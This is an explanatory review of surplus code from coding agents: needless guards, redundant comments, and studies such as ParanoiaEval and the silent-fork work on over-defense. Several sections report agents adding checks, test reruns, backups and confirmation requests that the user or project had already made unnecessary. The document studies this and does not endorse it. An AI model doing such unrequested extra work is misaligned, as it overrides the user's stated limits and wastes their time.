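Many of the largest rewrites in Zhu and colleagues' bug-repair test added broad checks or fallbacks. These are often good practice, but they are unnecessary when the failure can't happen or something else already handles it. Coding agents often add them even when it is clear from the project or the request that they aren't needed, and tests rarely reveal the excess. Models also leave out checks that programs do need.

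### When a guard is warranted

A guard is warranted if the failure can occur, no other part of the program handles it, and the guard's response is better than stopping with an error.

The empty-list check in `average` meets the first condition once the shop lists products without ratings. But the check is still unnecessary if the product page already skips the calculation for these products and prints "No ratings yet", and no other code calls `average`.

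The third condition depends on what the guard does. Without one, Python stops the short function with a "division by zero" error. A programmer could replace that with a clearer error:

```python
def average(values):
    if not values:
        raise ValueError("No ratings to average")
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

The program stops with or without the guard, so the guard only improves the error message. That may be worth two lines in a library with many users, but hardly in a function with one caller.

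Returning 0.0 lets the program continue, which is right if 0.0 suits every caller. It might suit the product page. But suppose the shop also ranks its categories by averaging the ratings of their products. A category with two products rated 4.0 and 5.0 scores 4.5. If the shop adds a product with no ratings, the returned 0.0 pulls the score down to 3.0. Nothing fails, and the category drops in the ranking. An error would have shown the programmer at once that the ranking needs a rule for unrated products.

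The shop can avoid this by keeping `average` strict and making the decision on the product page:

```python
stars = average(ratings) if ratings else 0.0
```

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes a prompt with similar advice. It tells agents to choose deliberately between raising an error, returning a documented special value and doing nothing, and to check inputs where data enters the program instead of throughout the code. It also warns that a check that rejects valid input is a new bug.

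### How ParanoiaEval tests restraint

ParanoiaEval, a benchmark by Luo and colleagues, has 200 pairs of tasks from 50 open-source Python and Go projects. In each pair, one version contains a fact that determines how the agent should treat a risk, and the other omits or reverses that fact.

The facts fall into four groups of 50, based on the standard responses to risk in guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

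| Treatment | What the fact establishes | Example of a fact | Unneeded work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | The failure cannot occur | The project supports only Python 3.10 or later | A fallback for older versions |
| Transfer | Someone or something else is responsible | A service tests every pull request automatically | Running all the tests as well |
| Mitigation | How much protection is enough | Running one test file "is all that is needed" | Running other tests |
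| Acceptance | The user has decided to bear the risk | The new version number is final | Asking the user to confirm it |

In the avoidance example, the agent has to change two lines to use `int.bit_count()`, which counts the 1s in a number's binary form. Every Python version the project supports has this method, so a fallback is unnecessary. In the other version of the task, according to a note in the file, a separate tool copies this code and still runs on Python 3.8, which lacks the method, so a fallback is reasonable.

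The *violation rate* is the share of runs with the fact present in which the agent does more about the risk than the fact allows. To see whether the fact makes a difference, Luo and colleagues also count how often the agent takes the same precautions when the fact is absent and they may be reasonable. If *V*₊ is the rate with the fact and *V*₋ the rate without it, then

evidence responsiveness = 1 − *V*₊ / *V*₋

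A responsiveness score of 100% means the agent always drops the extra work when the fact makes it unnecessary, and 0% means the fact has no effect. Claude Opus 5 did the extra work 58.7% of the time with the fact and 78.7% without it, so its responsiveness was 1 − 58.7/78.7, or about 25%. A low violation rate does not necessarily mean high responsiveness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest violation rate mainly because it rarely took these precautions in either version.

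### What the agents did

Luo and colleagues ran eight models three times on both versions of every task, for 9,600 runs. The Claude models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code and the GPT models in OpenAI's Codex.

| Model | Tasks completed | Violation rate | Responsiveness | Violation rate, avoidance only | Responsiveness, avoidance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.8% | 58.7% | 25.4% | 48.7% | 25.6% |
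| GPT-5.5 | 92.2% | 25.5% | 43.4% | 42.7% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.4% | 22.2% | 51.3% | 23.3% | 27.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.6% | 21.0% | 59.9% | 28.0% | 31.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.8% | 19.2% | 53.1% | 30.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.5% | 18.2% | 57.4% | 26.7% | 41.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.3% | 17.7% | 65.5% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.3% | 11.2% | 62.6% | 12.7% | 13.7% |

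The agents did less extra work when the request set limits. When the user stated how much checking was enough, the average rate of extra work fell from 78.5% to 26.4%. When the user had accepted the risk, the rate fell from 54.0% to 19.3%.

The agents responded much less to facts that ruled out a failure. In the avoidance tasks, they took the precaution in 39.2% of runs without the fact and 30.2% of runs with it, so about three-quarters of these precautions remained after they had become pointless. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most responsive model overall, but the fact made no difference to its behavior in the avoidance tasks. For transfer, the average rate fell only from 21.8% to 20.9%.

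It is unclear whether the agents overlooked the facts or ignored them. The facts about limits and accepted risks were in the request, where an agent could hardly miss them, while most of the others were in the project's files. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the treatment from the effect of the fact's location. More careful reading would help an agent that never notices that the project requires Python 3.10, but not one that notices and adds the fallback anyway.

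Tests did little to reveal these violations. Of the runs that contained one, 92.7% still passed, compared with an average pass rate of about 94% across all runs with the fact present.

### What the violation rates cover

The violation rates don't show how often agents write unnecessary guards in everyday work, because the benchmark concentrates on situations in which agents are known to be too cautious. To design the tasks, Luo and colleagues searched 18,922 real sessions with coding agents for cases of excessive caution and sorted the 5,574 they confirmed into 44 recurring situations.

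It also counts much that isn't code, such as extra test runs, backups and requests for confirmation, which waste time but don't add a needless `try` block to the program. Of the four treatments, avoidance is the closest to surplus code, but 10 of its 50 tasks are about backups or integrity checks for files. Its largest group, with 11 tasks, is about checks for missing, wrongly typed or out-of-range values that the program already rules out. The type checks in the long averaging function are of this kind.

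Luo and colleagues conclude that restraint is a separate ability from completing tasks. They base this on a rank correlation of 0.55 between task completion and violation rate, which was not statistically significant. With only eight models, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The data are compatible with no relationship, but also with a fairly strong one in which more capable models do *more* unneeded work. All eight models also completed between 88% and 98% of the tasks, a narrow range for detecting a relationship. Still, a model can complete nearly every task and violate the limits in most runs, as Claude Opus 5 did.

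The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the eight models under test. It agreed with human labels on 96.5% of 200 runs that it had not seen before. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged 3,200 of the runs again, each model's violation rate changed by at most 2.5 percentage points, so there is no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol favoured itself. The human labellers followed the same written rules as the judge, so their agreement shows that the judge applied the rules correctly, but not whether other programmers would object to the same actions.

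### What developers thought of the extra work

To test this, Luo and colleagues had 20 developers with at least five years of professional experience rate 800 runs in which the agent had completed the task and the fact was present. Half of the runs contained a violation. Each run received two ratings from 1 to 5, and the developers didn't know which model had produced a run or what the judge had decided.

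| Runs | Average satisfaction | Would accept as is |
|---|---|---|
| Without a violation | 3.85 | 78% |
| With a violation | 2.58 | 38% |
| With a minor violation | 3.05 | 52% |
| With a clear violation | 2.20 | 27% |

A minor violation added a line or two, or one small extra check. A clear violation might add a new file, a multi-line guard or a backup procedure. In the avoidance tasks alone, satisfaction was 2.72 and acceptance was 45% with a violation, compared with 3.82 and 78% without one.

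The study probably made the extra work easier to notice than it would be in an ordinary review. Each run's record included the fact that made the precaution unnecessary, which a reviewer on a busy project may not know, and the questionnaire asked developers to mark unnecessary actions. The runs with violations may also have been worse in other ways, although the researchers chose runs from the same tasks where they could. Still, even small additions lowered the ratings, so developers seem to mind precautions they know are pointless.

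### Where the extra checking starts

A second study by much the same team, *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), looked for the step at which an agent starts to do too much. It defines "over-defense" as defensive actions beyond what a task requires. The team created 368 tasks from 34 Python and Go projects and wrote two instructions for most of them. One states how much checking the user wants, such as running a named test file once. The other leaves this open, for example by asking the agent to "see whether the tests pass now".

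A rule-based program replayed each run's commands and marked the first excessive one. That command usually came at what the researchers call a *silent fork*, a step where the agent can choose between a proportionate action and an excessive one without affecting whether the task succeeds. For example, after the requested test passes, the agent can finish, run the same test again or run every test in the project, and the task is completed in all three cases.

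The researchers found 317 of these steps in successful runs by Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. In 316 of them, neither the excessive action nor its alternative changed the project's files. About two-thirds came early in the run, after no more than two actions.

They also ran four larger and newer models on 48 tasks from projects kept out of training. The table gives the share of runs with excessive work. The last column excludes runs in which the agent ran the full test suite.

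| Model | Amount of checking stated | Amount left open | Left open, without full-suite runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.6% | 64.0% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.7% | 78.5% | 25.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.4% | 82.6% | 31.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21.4% | 97.9% | 43.2% |

The high rates in the third column depend on a debatable rule. When a user asks whether "the tests" pass without naming any, the checker counts running all of them as excessive, though that is a reasonable reading of the request. The last column, which covers mostly repeated runs and unrequested checks, is a safer estimate of needless work. By either measure, stating the amount made a large difference.

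Excessive runs succeeded about as often as the others. But when the researchers compared two successful runs of the same task by the same larger model, the excessive one typically took 1.46 times as long.

### Why a reward for success leaves the habit alone

Silent forks help explain why training on test results doesn't remove this behaviour. If the reward depends only on success, and every action *a* available in situation *s* has the same probability *c* of success, then the expected reward is *c* whatever the model does. Training adjusts the model's probabilities π(*a*|*s*) in the direction of

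Σ ∇π(*a*|*s*) × *c* = *c* × ∇Σ π(*a*|*s*) = *c* × ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the step has no effect on training. This explains how the habit could survive training, but not how it began. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy suspects that reinforcement learning caused it.

An obvious remedy is to reward a run only if it succeeds *and* contains no excessive action. Luo, Liu and colleagues tried this with a common method that has the model attempt each task several times and learns from differences in reward between the attempts. If a run passes *m* silent forks, and the model acts proportionately at them with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, the whole run earns the reward with probability ρ = *p*₁ × … × *p*ₘ. A group of *G* attempts contains both rewarded and unrewarded runs with probability

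1 − (1 − ρ)ᴳ − ρᴳ

Suppose the model shows restraint half the time at each fork and makes six attempts. With one fork, the group has a 97% chance of containing both restrained and excessive runs. With four forks, ρ, the chance that a run shows restraint at every fork, falls to 1/16, and the chance of a mixed group drops to 32%. In the remaining groups, every attempt earns the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. Rewards were identical in 71% of the groups whose instruction left the amount of checking open. After 12 rounds of training, the rate of excessive runs on the test tasks was 64.6%, no better than the 59.4% at the start.

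The researchers had more success when they trained the model at the fork, the point in a run where it chooses between a proportionate action and an excessive one. Their method, ForkDPO, gives the model pairs of actions from that point and trains it to prefer the proportionate one. The rate of excessive runs fell from 70.3% to 58.9%, and the median run time fell from 143 seconds to 90. Training on pairs from random steps lowered the rate only to 67.7%. ForkDPO barely changed how often the model ran the full test suite, so nearly all the improvement came from fewer repeated runs and extra checks.

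Some of the training pairs taught the opposite, that the model should run a required check before finishing. In an earlier trial without these pairs, the model skipped the required check in up to 11.9% of runs on the test sets. It also added needless guard code in 2 of 34 runs on tasks designed to detect it, while the original model added none. Two cases are too few to establish a trade-off, but they suggest that teaching a model to test less does not necessarily make its code simpler.

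The study contains little else about guards in code. Only three of the 368 tasks involved adding a new feature to a function, where an agent might add a needless check. The others involved running tests, adding an entry to a list or deleting a file.

### Missing guards

The idea that models add too many guards seems to conflict with Improta and colleagues' view that models write short functions partly because they omit error handling. *Artificial-Intelligence Generated Code Considered Harmful* (2024) also describes model-written code as "bare-bones" and lacking in defensive programming.

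More direct evidence comes from Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code*. They gave four small models 230 Java tasks from real projects and counted the conditions in each function, such as `x > 5` in an `if` statement. Among the functions that compiled, 43.1% had fewer conditions than the human version, 42.9% had the same number and 14.1% had more.

Li and colleagues call the functions with fewer conditions less robust. Their index gives equal credit to conditions that match the human code and to new ones. If the model's function has *A* different conditions and the human one has *B*, the index therefore reduces to

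*A* / *B* − 1

Any extra condition raises the score, even one that checks for an impossible failure. But when the researchers read 400 of the functions with low scores, more than 90% of the problems they found were missing conditional checks, most often for a null value, which in Java means that a variable refers to nothing. In 70% of cases, the problem was in the function's first line, where programmers usually check inputs.

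In 69% of the cases where a check was missing, `if` was among the three words or symbols that the model ranked as most likely at that point. Li and colleagues then made the models more likely to choose `if` whenever it ranked that highly. For Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, this raised the average number of conditions per function from 1.97, close to the 2.03 in the human code, to 5.40, while the share of functions that passed their tests fell from 39.1% to 37.0%. Pass rates rose for some other models, so the extra conditions were not always harmful, but the experiment shows that a model can easily go from about as many conditions as a human to far too many.

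These models are small and date from 2024, and each wrote a single function from a description and some context. Newer models working as agents may well have moved towards adding too many guards. Neither study of over-defence can show whether they have also stopped leaving out necessary guards. In the `bit_count()` task, for instance, the reference solution has no fallback even when the code may run on Python 3.8, and the tests accept this.

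### Guards in the wrong places

A model can add too many guards and too few in the same program, because deciding whether a guard is needed often requires information from elsewhere in the code. A function doesn't show what calls it, which inputs earlier code has already checked, or what the program should do after a failure. Without that information, a model can write plausible checks but can't tell which ones are needed.

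Other findings fit this explanation. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that models often raise a generic error where a specific one would let the rest of the program identify what went wrong. It suggests that choosing a specific error requires knowing how the whole application handles failures. *DualGauge* (2025) audited a small sample of 60 failed solutions and found that the security failures typically came from defences that were present but incomplete. Agents wrote their own tests and had no reason to improve a partial guard that passed them.

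The shop could end up with code like this:

```python
def add_rating(product, form):
    product.ratings.append(int(form["stars"]))

def page_rating(product):
    if product is None or not isinstance(product.ratings, list):
        return 0.0
    return average(product.ratings)
```

Suppose the shop gives every product a list of ratings when it creates the product, and calls `page_rating` only for products that exist. Both checks in `page_rating` are then unnecessary. If `average` is the strict version, the page still fails for a new product, because neither check covers an empty list. `add_rating` also accepts any number a visitor's browser sends, so one person can give a product 500 stars.

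This code would look cautious to someone who only counted its checks. To fix it, a programmer would delete both existing checks, add one for the empty list, and reject ratings outside 1 to 5 when they arrive.

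## Comments and docstrings that repeat the code

Every line of the long averaging program in the shop example ends with a comment, such as `# Add up the values`, and a programmer could delete all of them without losing any information. Comments don't affect what a program does, so tests can't detect unnecessary ones.

It is unclear whether models write more comments than people do, but one study found that redundant comments were far more common in hard-to-read model code than in hard-to-read human code. Some models solve fewer programming problems when comments are banned.

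### Four kinds of comment

A comment can say what the code does, why it does it, how to call it, or what somebody has just changed. Suppose the shop used to show the median rating and has switched to the mean:

| The comment says | Example | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| What the code does | `# Divide the total by the count` | Someone learning Python |
| Why it does it | `# Mean, because our suppliers' sites show the mean` | Anyone who might change the line |
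| How to call it | `"""Return the mean of a non-empty list."""` | Anyone who calls the function without reading it |
| What somebody changed | `# Now uses the mean instead of the median` | The reviewer of that change |

The first example is a narrating comment, which is unnecessary for anyone who can read the line below it. A one-line summary above 20 lines of dense arithmetic also says what the code does, but it saves the reader some work. The comment about the suppliers is the hardest to replace, because the reason it gives appears nowhere in the code. The note about the median belongs in the pull request, because most readers won't care what the function used to do once the change is merged.

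Wang and colleagues count narrating comments, notes about changes, and any docstring that the human fix lacks as "excessive documentation", even if the docstring would help a caller. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) prompts a model to add helpful comments to existing code, with instructions not to write comments like `i = 0 // set i to 0` or notes about what it changed.

Docstrings can repeat the code at greater length. A model might write this:

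```python
def average(values):
    """Calculate the average of a list of values.

    Args:
        values: The list of values to average.

    Returns:
        The average of the values.
    """
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

This docstring takes eight lines and is less useful than the short one in the table because it doesn't mention that the list must not be empty. Some projects require this layout, and tools can turn it into a reference manual. The layout makes sense for a published library but is hard to justify for a two-line function with one caller.

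Style rules can encourage comments and docstrings that repeat the code. In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) told 14 models to follow Google's Python style guide. They told the models to comment only on code that isn't obvious, but also to give every function a docstring. Comments and docstrings grew from 23% to 46% of the models' output.

### How much models comment

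Models differ enormously in how much they comment. Pan and colleagues measured the share of tokens in comments for 88 models on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems. Comments made up 71.4% of the tokens from a March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.1% of those from OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, though the two models solved almost the same share of the problems (81.5% and 81.0%). For nearly half of the 88 models, comments made up more than a fifth of the tokens, but the study did not measure human solutions for comparison.

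Mao and colleagues studied code in real projects and reached different conclusions in two versions of their paper. In the first, comments made up 18.01% of the lines in files containing model-written code and 17.96% in human-written files. In the revised version, which matched the samples more closely, they concluded that model-written code is more heavily commented, although the number of comment lines per file did not differ significantly. If the result depends this much on the choice of sample, the difference is probably small. The sample may also over-represent developers who comment a lot, because it includes only code with a comment crediting it to a tool.

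*Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* (Ashkenazi, Brenner and colleagues, 2025) reports that both people and models comment frequently when solving programming problems. The paper studies older models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Redundant comments and missing explanations

A comment ratio counts comments that repeat the code together with comments that give useful reasons, so it can't show which kind a model writes. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) read the code itself in *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*. They collected 1,000 Python functions from open-source projects and 1,735 solutions from LeetCode, a programming practice site, all written by people before 2022. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.6, then wrote their own versions.

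A program that scored readability from features such as layout, naming and comments gave the human and model code similar scores. The researchers then sampled 1,000 of the tasks, compared the human code for each with the highest-scoring model version, and recorded what was wrong with the lower-scoring of the two. The human code scored lower in 733 pairs and the model code in 267.

| Problem | Less readable human code | Less readable model code |
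|---|---|---|
| Redundant comments | 3 (0.4%) | 24 (9%) |
| Missing explanation | 60 (8%) | 10 (4%) |
| Excessive complexity | 41 (6%) | 48 (18%) |
| Inconsistent style | 58 (8%) | 15 (6%) |

Redundant comments were about 22 times as common in the less readable model code as in the human code, while people more often left out explanations that readers needed. Still, fewer than one in ten of the less readable model samples had redundant comments, and twice as many were excessively complex.

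The study's design may have influenced both findings about comments. For the functions from open-source projects, the researchers turned the human docstring into the request and compared only the function's body, so they may have removed some of the human explanation. Because they chose the most readable model version for each task, they probably also missed some of the worst comments.

Ye and colleagues also show that a model can improve its comments on request. In their example, a function that classifies numbers had three comments, including "Check whether the number is even or odd". When the user asked for a more readable version without unnecessary comments, the model removed all three and added one explaining that zero needs separate treatment because it has no sign.

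Pan and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite sort comments written by 13 models, including itself, by purpose. For every model, most comment lines (56% to 91%) described what the code does, and between 4% and 41% gave a reason. But descriptions of what the code does can be useful, for example when they name an algorithm or explain what a variable means. Comments that describe a single step are the closest to comments that repeat the code, and Gemini's labels for these matched human labels little better than chance. The study therefore can't show how many of the comments were redundant.

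*An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides even weaker evidence. The researchers ran eight detectors of model-written text on the comments in eight repositories and sorted samples of the flagged comments by type. "Explanation" made up 14.5% to 81.5% of the samples, depending on the repository, while descriptions of how to use a function never exceeded 3%. However, "explanation" was the category for everything that didn't fit elsewhere, so it includes both comments that give reasons and comments that narrate the code.

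The detectors were also unreliable. They wrongly flagged between 16% and 56% of the human comments that Ji and colleagues used to calibrate them. In most of the repositories, the share of flagged comments hardly changed between 2021 and 2025, although ChatGPT only appeared in late 2022. Humans must therefore have written many of the flagged comments.

### Comments that help the model

The strongest argument for letting models write comments is that doing so may help them write correct code. A model writes a program one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. Ashkenazi and colleagues explain that an accurate comment therefore acts like a small task description for the code that follows. A comment that only repeats the code for a human reader may still have helped the model write it.

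Pan and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In the first, a stronger model described its solution to a LiveCodeBench problem in a block of comments, and a weaker model had to continue from there. When the stronger model's solution was correct, the comments raised the weaker models' solve rate by an average of 17.2 percentage points. Comments about a different problem lowered it by 20.8 points.

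In one case, Qwen3-8B multiplied a set of counts when it had no comments to work from, but solved the problem when given comments explaining that the answer was a sum. Shuffling the lines of the correct comments preserved about two-thirds of the benefit, so the comments seem to work more as separate hints than as a step-by-step argument.

These comments gave the weaker models information they might not have produced themselves. The second experiment is closer to normal use because 14 models wrote their own comments under different instructions. The last two columns of the table show how many models had a success rate that changed by more than chance would explain.

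| Instruction | Average tokens | Share in comments | Models that solved more | Models that solved fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 463 | 23% | – | – |
| Write no comments | 368 | 6% | 0 | 4 |
| Keep comments short and rare | 411 | 15% | 0 | 3 |
| Write dense, detailed comments | 740 | 55% | 4 | 2 |
| Say what the code does | 566 | 50% | 2 | 3 |
| Say why the code does it | 658 | 55% | 4 | 2 |

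The ban on comments lowered the success rates of four models by 6.1 to 14.5 points and made no clear difference to the other ten. The three models with the largest losses normally used at least 39% of their tokens for comments, often in a long block at the start.

Some models seem to benefit from writing comments. The case for comments that narrate the code is weaker, because asking models to say what the code does hurt more of them than it helped. Asking for reasons worked better, but the numbers are small, and GPT-OSS-120B improved by similar amounts with either instruction.

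The effect of the comments is also hard to separate from that of other changes in the code. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 603 tokens by default and solved 64.3% of the problems. When told to write no comments, it averaged 269 tokens and solved 58.2%. Comments made up about 23% of its default output, or roughly 136 tokens, so they account for less than half of the 334-token drop. The model also wrote less code, which may have contributed to the lower success rate.

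The main experiments used contest problems, and newer models may respond differently. A model that reasons at length before writing code can work out the solution in its reasoning, so it may depend less on comments.

### Banning comments or removing them later

A developer who doesn't want surplus comments can tell the model not to write them, or let it comment freely and remove them before review. The second approach keeps any benefit the comments had while the model was writing, and removing ordinary comments doesn't change what the program does. But the model still has to generate them, and DeepSeek-V3.2's programs would still be roughly 467 tokens long after removal, compared with 269 when comments are banned. None of the studies cited here tests removal before review.

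A simple tool can strip every comment, but it would also delete reasons, instructions for callers, and comments that control other tools, such as those that make a code checker ignore a line. A person or another model therefore has to decide which comments to keep. In the shop example, that means deleting "Divide the total by the count" and keeping the comment about the suppliers' sites.

Whether to ban comments or remove them afterwards depends on the model. Pan and colleagues suggest first comparing the model's results with and without comments. If the success rate stays the same, banning comments is simpler and usually cheaper. GPT-5.4 Nano solved 59.6% of the problems by default but only 46.1% when comments were banned, so removing its comments afterwards would be safer.

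Coding agents have another reason to keep comments that explain why the code is written as it is. In SlopCodeBench, an agent returns to its own program without the earlier conversation. If it chose the mean to match the suppliers' sites, a comment may be the only record of that reason.

### Comments that become false

Even a useful comment can become false when the code or the facts change. Suppose a programmer once explained why `average` needed no guard, and somebody later added one for new products without ratings:

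```python
def average(values):
    # No guard needed: every product has a rating
    return sum(values) / len(values) if values else 0.0
```

A program can work even when one of its comments is false, but a programmer who believes the comment might delete a guard the code needs. No test fails when a comment becomes false, so whoever changes the code has to check the comments around it too. Comments that only narrate the code aren't worth this work, because they tell the reader nothing new. A note that the function "now uses the mean" can become outdated with the next change. Keeping comments accurate is enough work that researchers have built tools for it, such as *LLMCup* (2025), which uses language models to update comments.

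False comments can mislead models as well as people. In another test, Pan and colleagues changed one central step in each correct block of comments, altering about two lines in ten. The altered comments no longer helped any of the four weaker models. Qwen3-8B solved 70.8% of the problems with the correct comments, 53.6% with none and 48.2% with the altered ones.

They found a similar risk in real Java projects when they gave the same four models comments written for a different task. These comments turned 65 successes into failures and only 18 failures into successes. Both tests placed deliberately wrong comments directly before the new code, so they don't show how often ordinary outdated comments cause bugs.

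Commented-out code is another hazard, because it can lead AI assistants to write more defects. *Comment Traps* (2025), which examines this effect, found commented-out code in 85% of 6,403 popular Python projects. In 48% of the projects, at least some of it was defective. There is little reason to keep such code, because a project's version history already stores it.

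## The argument that models imitate enterprise code

One explanation for surplus code is that models copy it from people. Business software often has many interfaces, factories and layers because several teams have to change it over many years. Models learn to program from public code, which includes some business software. A model might therefore add the same structure to a two-line function that doesn't need it.

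This explanation is a conjecture by practitioners, not a research finding. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Public training code contains a lot of layered business software and tutorial code.
2. Models reproduce the style of the code they learned from.
3. They keep to that style even when the task is small.
4. Small tasks therefore get the structure of large ones.

There is good evidence that training code affects the code a model writes. But researchers have mostly tested this with bugs and security flaws, and hardly at all with needless classes.

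### What the training code contains

Developers who describe their code data usually break it down by programming language. *CodeGeeX* (2023), the report on an early open code model, lists 28.5% C++, 26.7% Python and 16.0% Java. C#, which like Java is common in business software, made up only 0.01%. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) reports that 20 million of the 305 million files in the data for StarCoder, another open model, were Java files, or about 7%.

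These figures are weak evidence about code structure, since a Java file can come from a payment system or a student's homework. *Automatically Categorising GitHub Repositories by Application Domain* (2022) notes that GitHub doesn't label projects by type and that there are few ways to separate engineered software from personal projects.

*A Dataset of Enterprise-Driven Open Source Software* (Spinellis, Kotti and colleagues, 2020) uses contributors' email addresses to identify 17,264 GitHub projects developed mainly by companies. This shows that company code is available to copy, but not that it makes up much of any training set. A company's project can also be a small tool without layers of abstraction, and much of the software that banks and insurers use internally is private.

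Outsiders can't check the premise for many leading models. Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, note that even the developers of open models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 don't release their pretraining data. The Stack v2, which *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* calls the industry standard, is public, and *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes its contents by language and source.

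The evidence for tutorial code is better. *SmolLM2* (2025) describes how developers built a dataset called Stack-Edu by having a model score code for its educational value. The scoring prompt favoured programs resembling "a school exercise, a tutorial", and the top mark required "step-by-step explanations and comments". Filtering by these scores kept about 125 billion of 450 billion tokens.

Other researchers have since used the dataset or its scoring method. *IMU-1* (2026) describes a small model whose developers kept only Python files that scored above 3.75 out of 5, and later above 4.1. The training mix for the experiments in *Edu-QuRating* (2026) was 20% Python files from Stack-Edu, with no other dedicated code data. Some models have therefore learned from code chosen partly for its explanatory comments, but these are small research models.

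### Do models reproduce the style of their training code?

Language models learn programmers' conventions even in small details. In *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?*, Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained simple language models on popular Java and Python projects, then rewrote expressions in other projects without changing their meaning, much like turning `i = i+1` into `i = 1+i`. The models generally assigned lower probabilities to the rewritten forms. But choosing between two forms of one expression is very different from deciding whether to add an interface.

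A more direct test is to change the training code and see whether the output changes. Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, fine-tuned a small DeepSeek-Coder model on 4.4 million Python functions. A code scanner had flagged 5% of these functions for quality problems. The scanner flagged 5.85% of the 551,641 functions the model then wrote. When the researchers removed the flagged and syntactically invalid functions from the training data and trained the model again, the share fell to 2.16%. The two versions solved about the same share of test problems.

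This is good evidence that models copy faults, but 582 of the scanner's 686 rules concern security and only 16 concern maintainability. Copying common patterns also doesn't easily explain why the model produced surplus code that was rare in this training set, such as `if` statements that do the same thing whether or not the condition is true.

*Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 papers and found 101 reported links between problems in training data and problems in generated code, 61 of them about correctness. Only one linked badly structured training code to badly structured output, and that link was an interpretation of results. Another paper in the review found that generated code handled abnormal inputs at least as well as human code in 94.2% of cases. It suggested, without establishing it, that models had learned a habit of checking inputs,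 which would fit the needless type checks in the long averaging program.

Studies of code smells make similar inferences. *Clean Code, Better Models* (2025) found more than 200,000 smells in a Python training set and also found smells in models' output. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* found that smells in model-written code correlate strongly with smells in human code, and suggests that the training data is the cause. But the same correlation would appear if some tasks were hard for anyone to code neatly.

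*How Propense Are Large Language Models at Producing Code Smells?* (2024) also suggests public training code as a possible cause but leaves the study of causes to other researchers. Kadam describes later work that connects the tendency to produce code smells with model size, architecture, prompt wording and the method of choosing each token. Training data is therefore unlikely to be the only influence.

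Models also imitate code in the prompt, but only partly. Xu and colleagues gave six models an accepted human solution and told them to revise it. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical word counts, the models' Python scored 0.21–0.27 against the human code without the solution and 0.50–0.85 with it. The instruction to revise makes this rise unsurprising. The revised Python was generally a little more compact than code the models wrote from scratch, but the revised C and C++ was less compact.

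In *Show and Tell* (2025), examples in the prompt made code less verbose, but the models kept some of their usual verbosity. Explicit instructions worked better. A model that only copied the style of its prompt should have followed the examples more closely.

### Does the habit reach small tasks?

Fujii and colleagues accidentally produced some of the best evidence that a style can carry over to small tasks. They had a model rewrite a large collection of Python files to follow Google's style guide, including its naming rules, and then continued pretraining Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on the rewritten files. Llama's score rose by 7 to 9 points on one set of short problems but fell by about 10 points on another, called MBPP. The researchers attribute the drop to naming, because MBPP's tests expect functions with unconventional names and the renaming habit caused mismatches. However, a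 naming habit is much simpler than a habit of adding layers of abstraction, so the second may not carry over as easily.

If models learned to over-engineer from public code, base models, which have only been pretrained, should already do it. In *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on tasks such as filling in a missing line or completing a function. They read 50 failed answers from each model on each benchmark. The table shows the share that failed because of extra or redundant code.

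| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, base | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, tuned | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, base | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Infilling | 10% | 48% | 42% | 94% |
| ClassEval Infilling | 2% | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| SAFIM (infilling) | 22% | 22% | 10% | 58% |
| ClassEval Completion | 6% | 48% | 34% | 98% |
| BigCodeBench Complete | 0% | 6% | 16% | 22% |

Base models also write surplus code, but it accounted for a larger share of failures after tuning in nine of the ten comparisons. The researchers also searched all the answers, including correct ones, for function and class declarations. In the infilling tasks, these appeared in about 1% of answers from the DeepSeek base models and 13% to 17% of answers from the tuned ones.

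These results suggest that pretraining isn't the whole explanation, but "extra code" here includes code the model kept writing after it had finished the task, which is a different fault from building a needless factory. The models are also small and old.

More surplus after tuning doesn't rule out imitation either, because instruction tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, often written by other models. In one method that Chang and colleagues describe, a model repeatedly rewrites simple requests into more complex ones. A tuned model could therefore be copying other models' elaborate answers instead of enterprise code written by people.

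Tuning can also suppress a habit from pretraining. In an experiment with essays instead of code, *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted 28 formatting features, such as headings, in ten essays by a base Llama model and 5 in essays by its tuned version.

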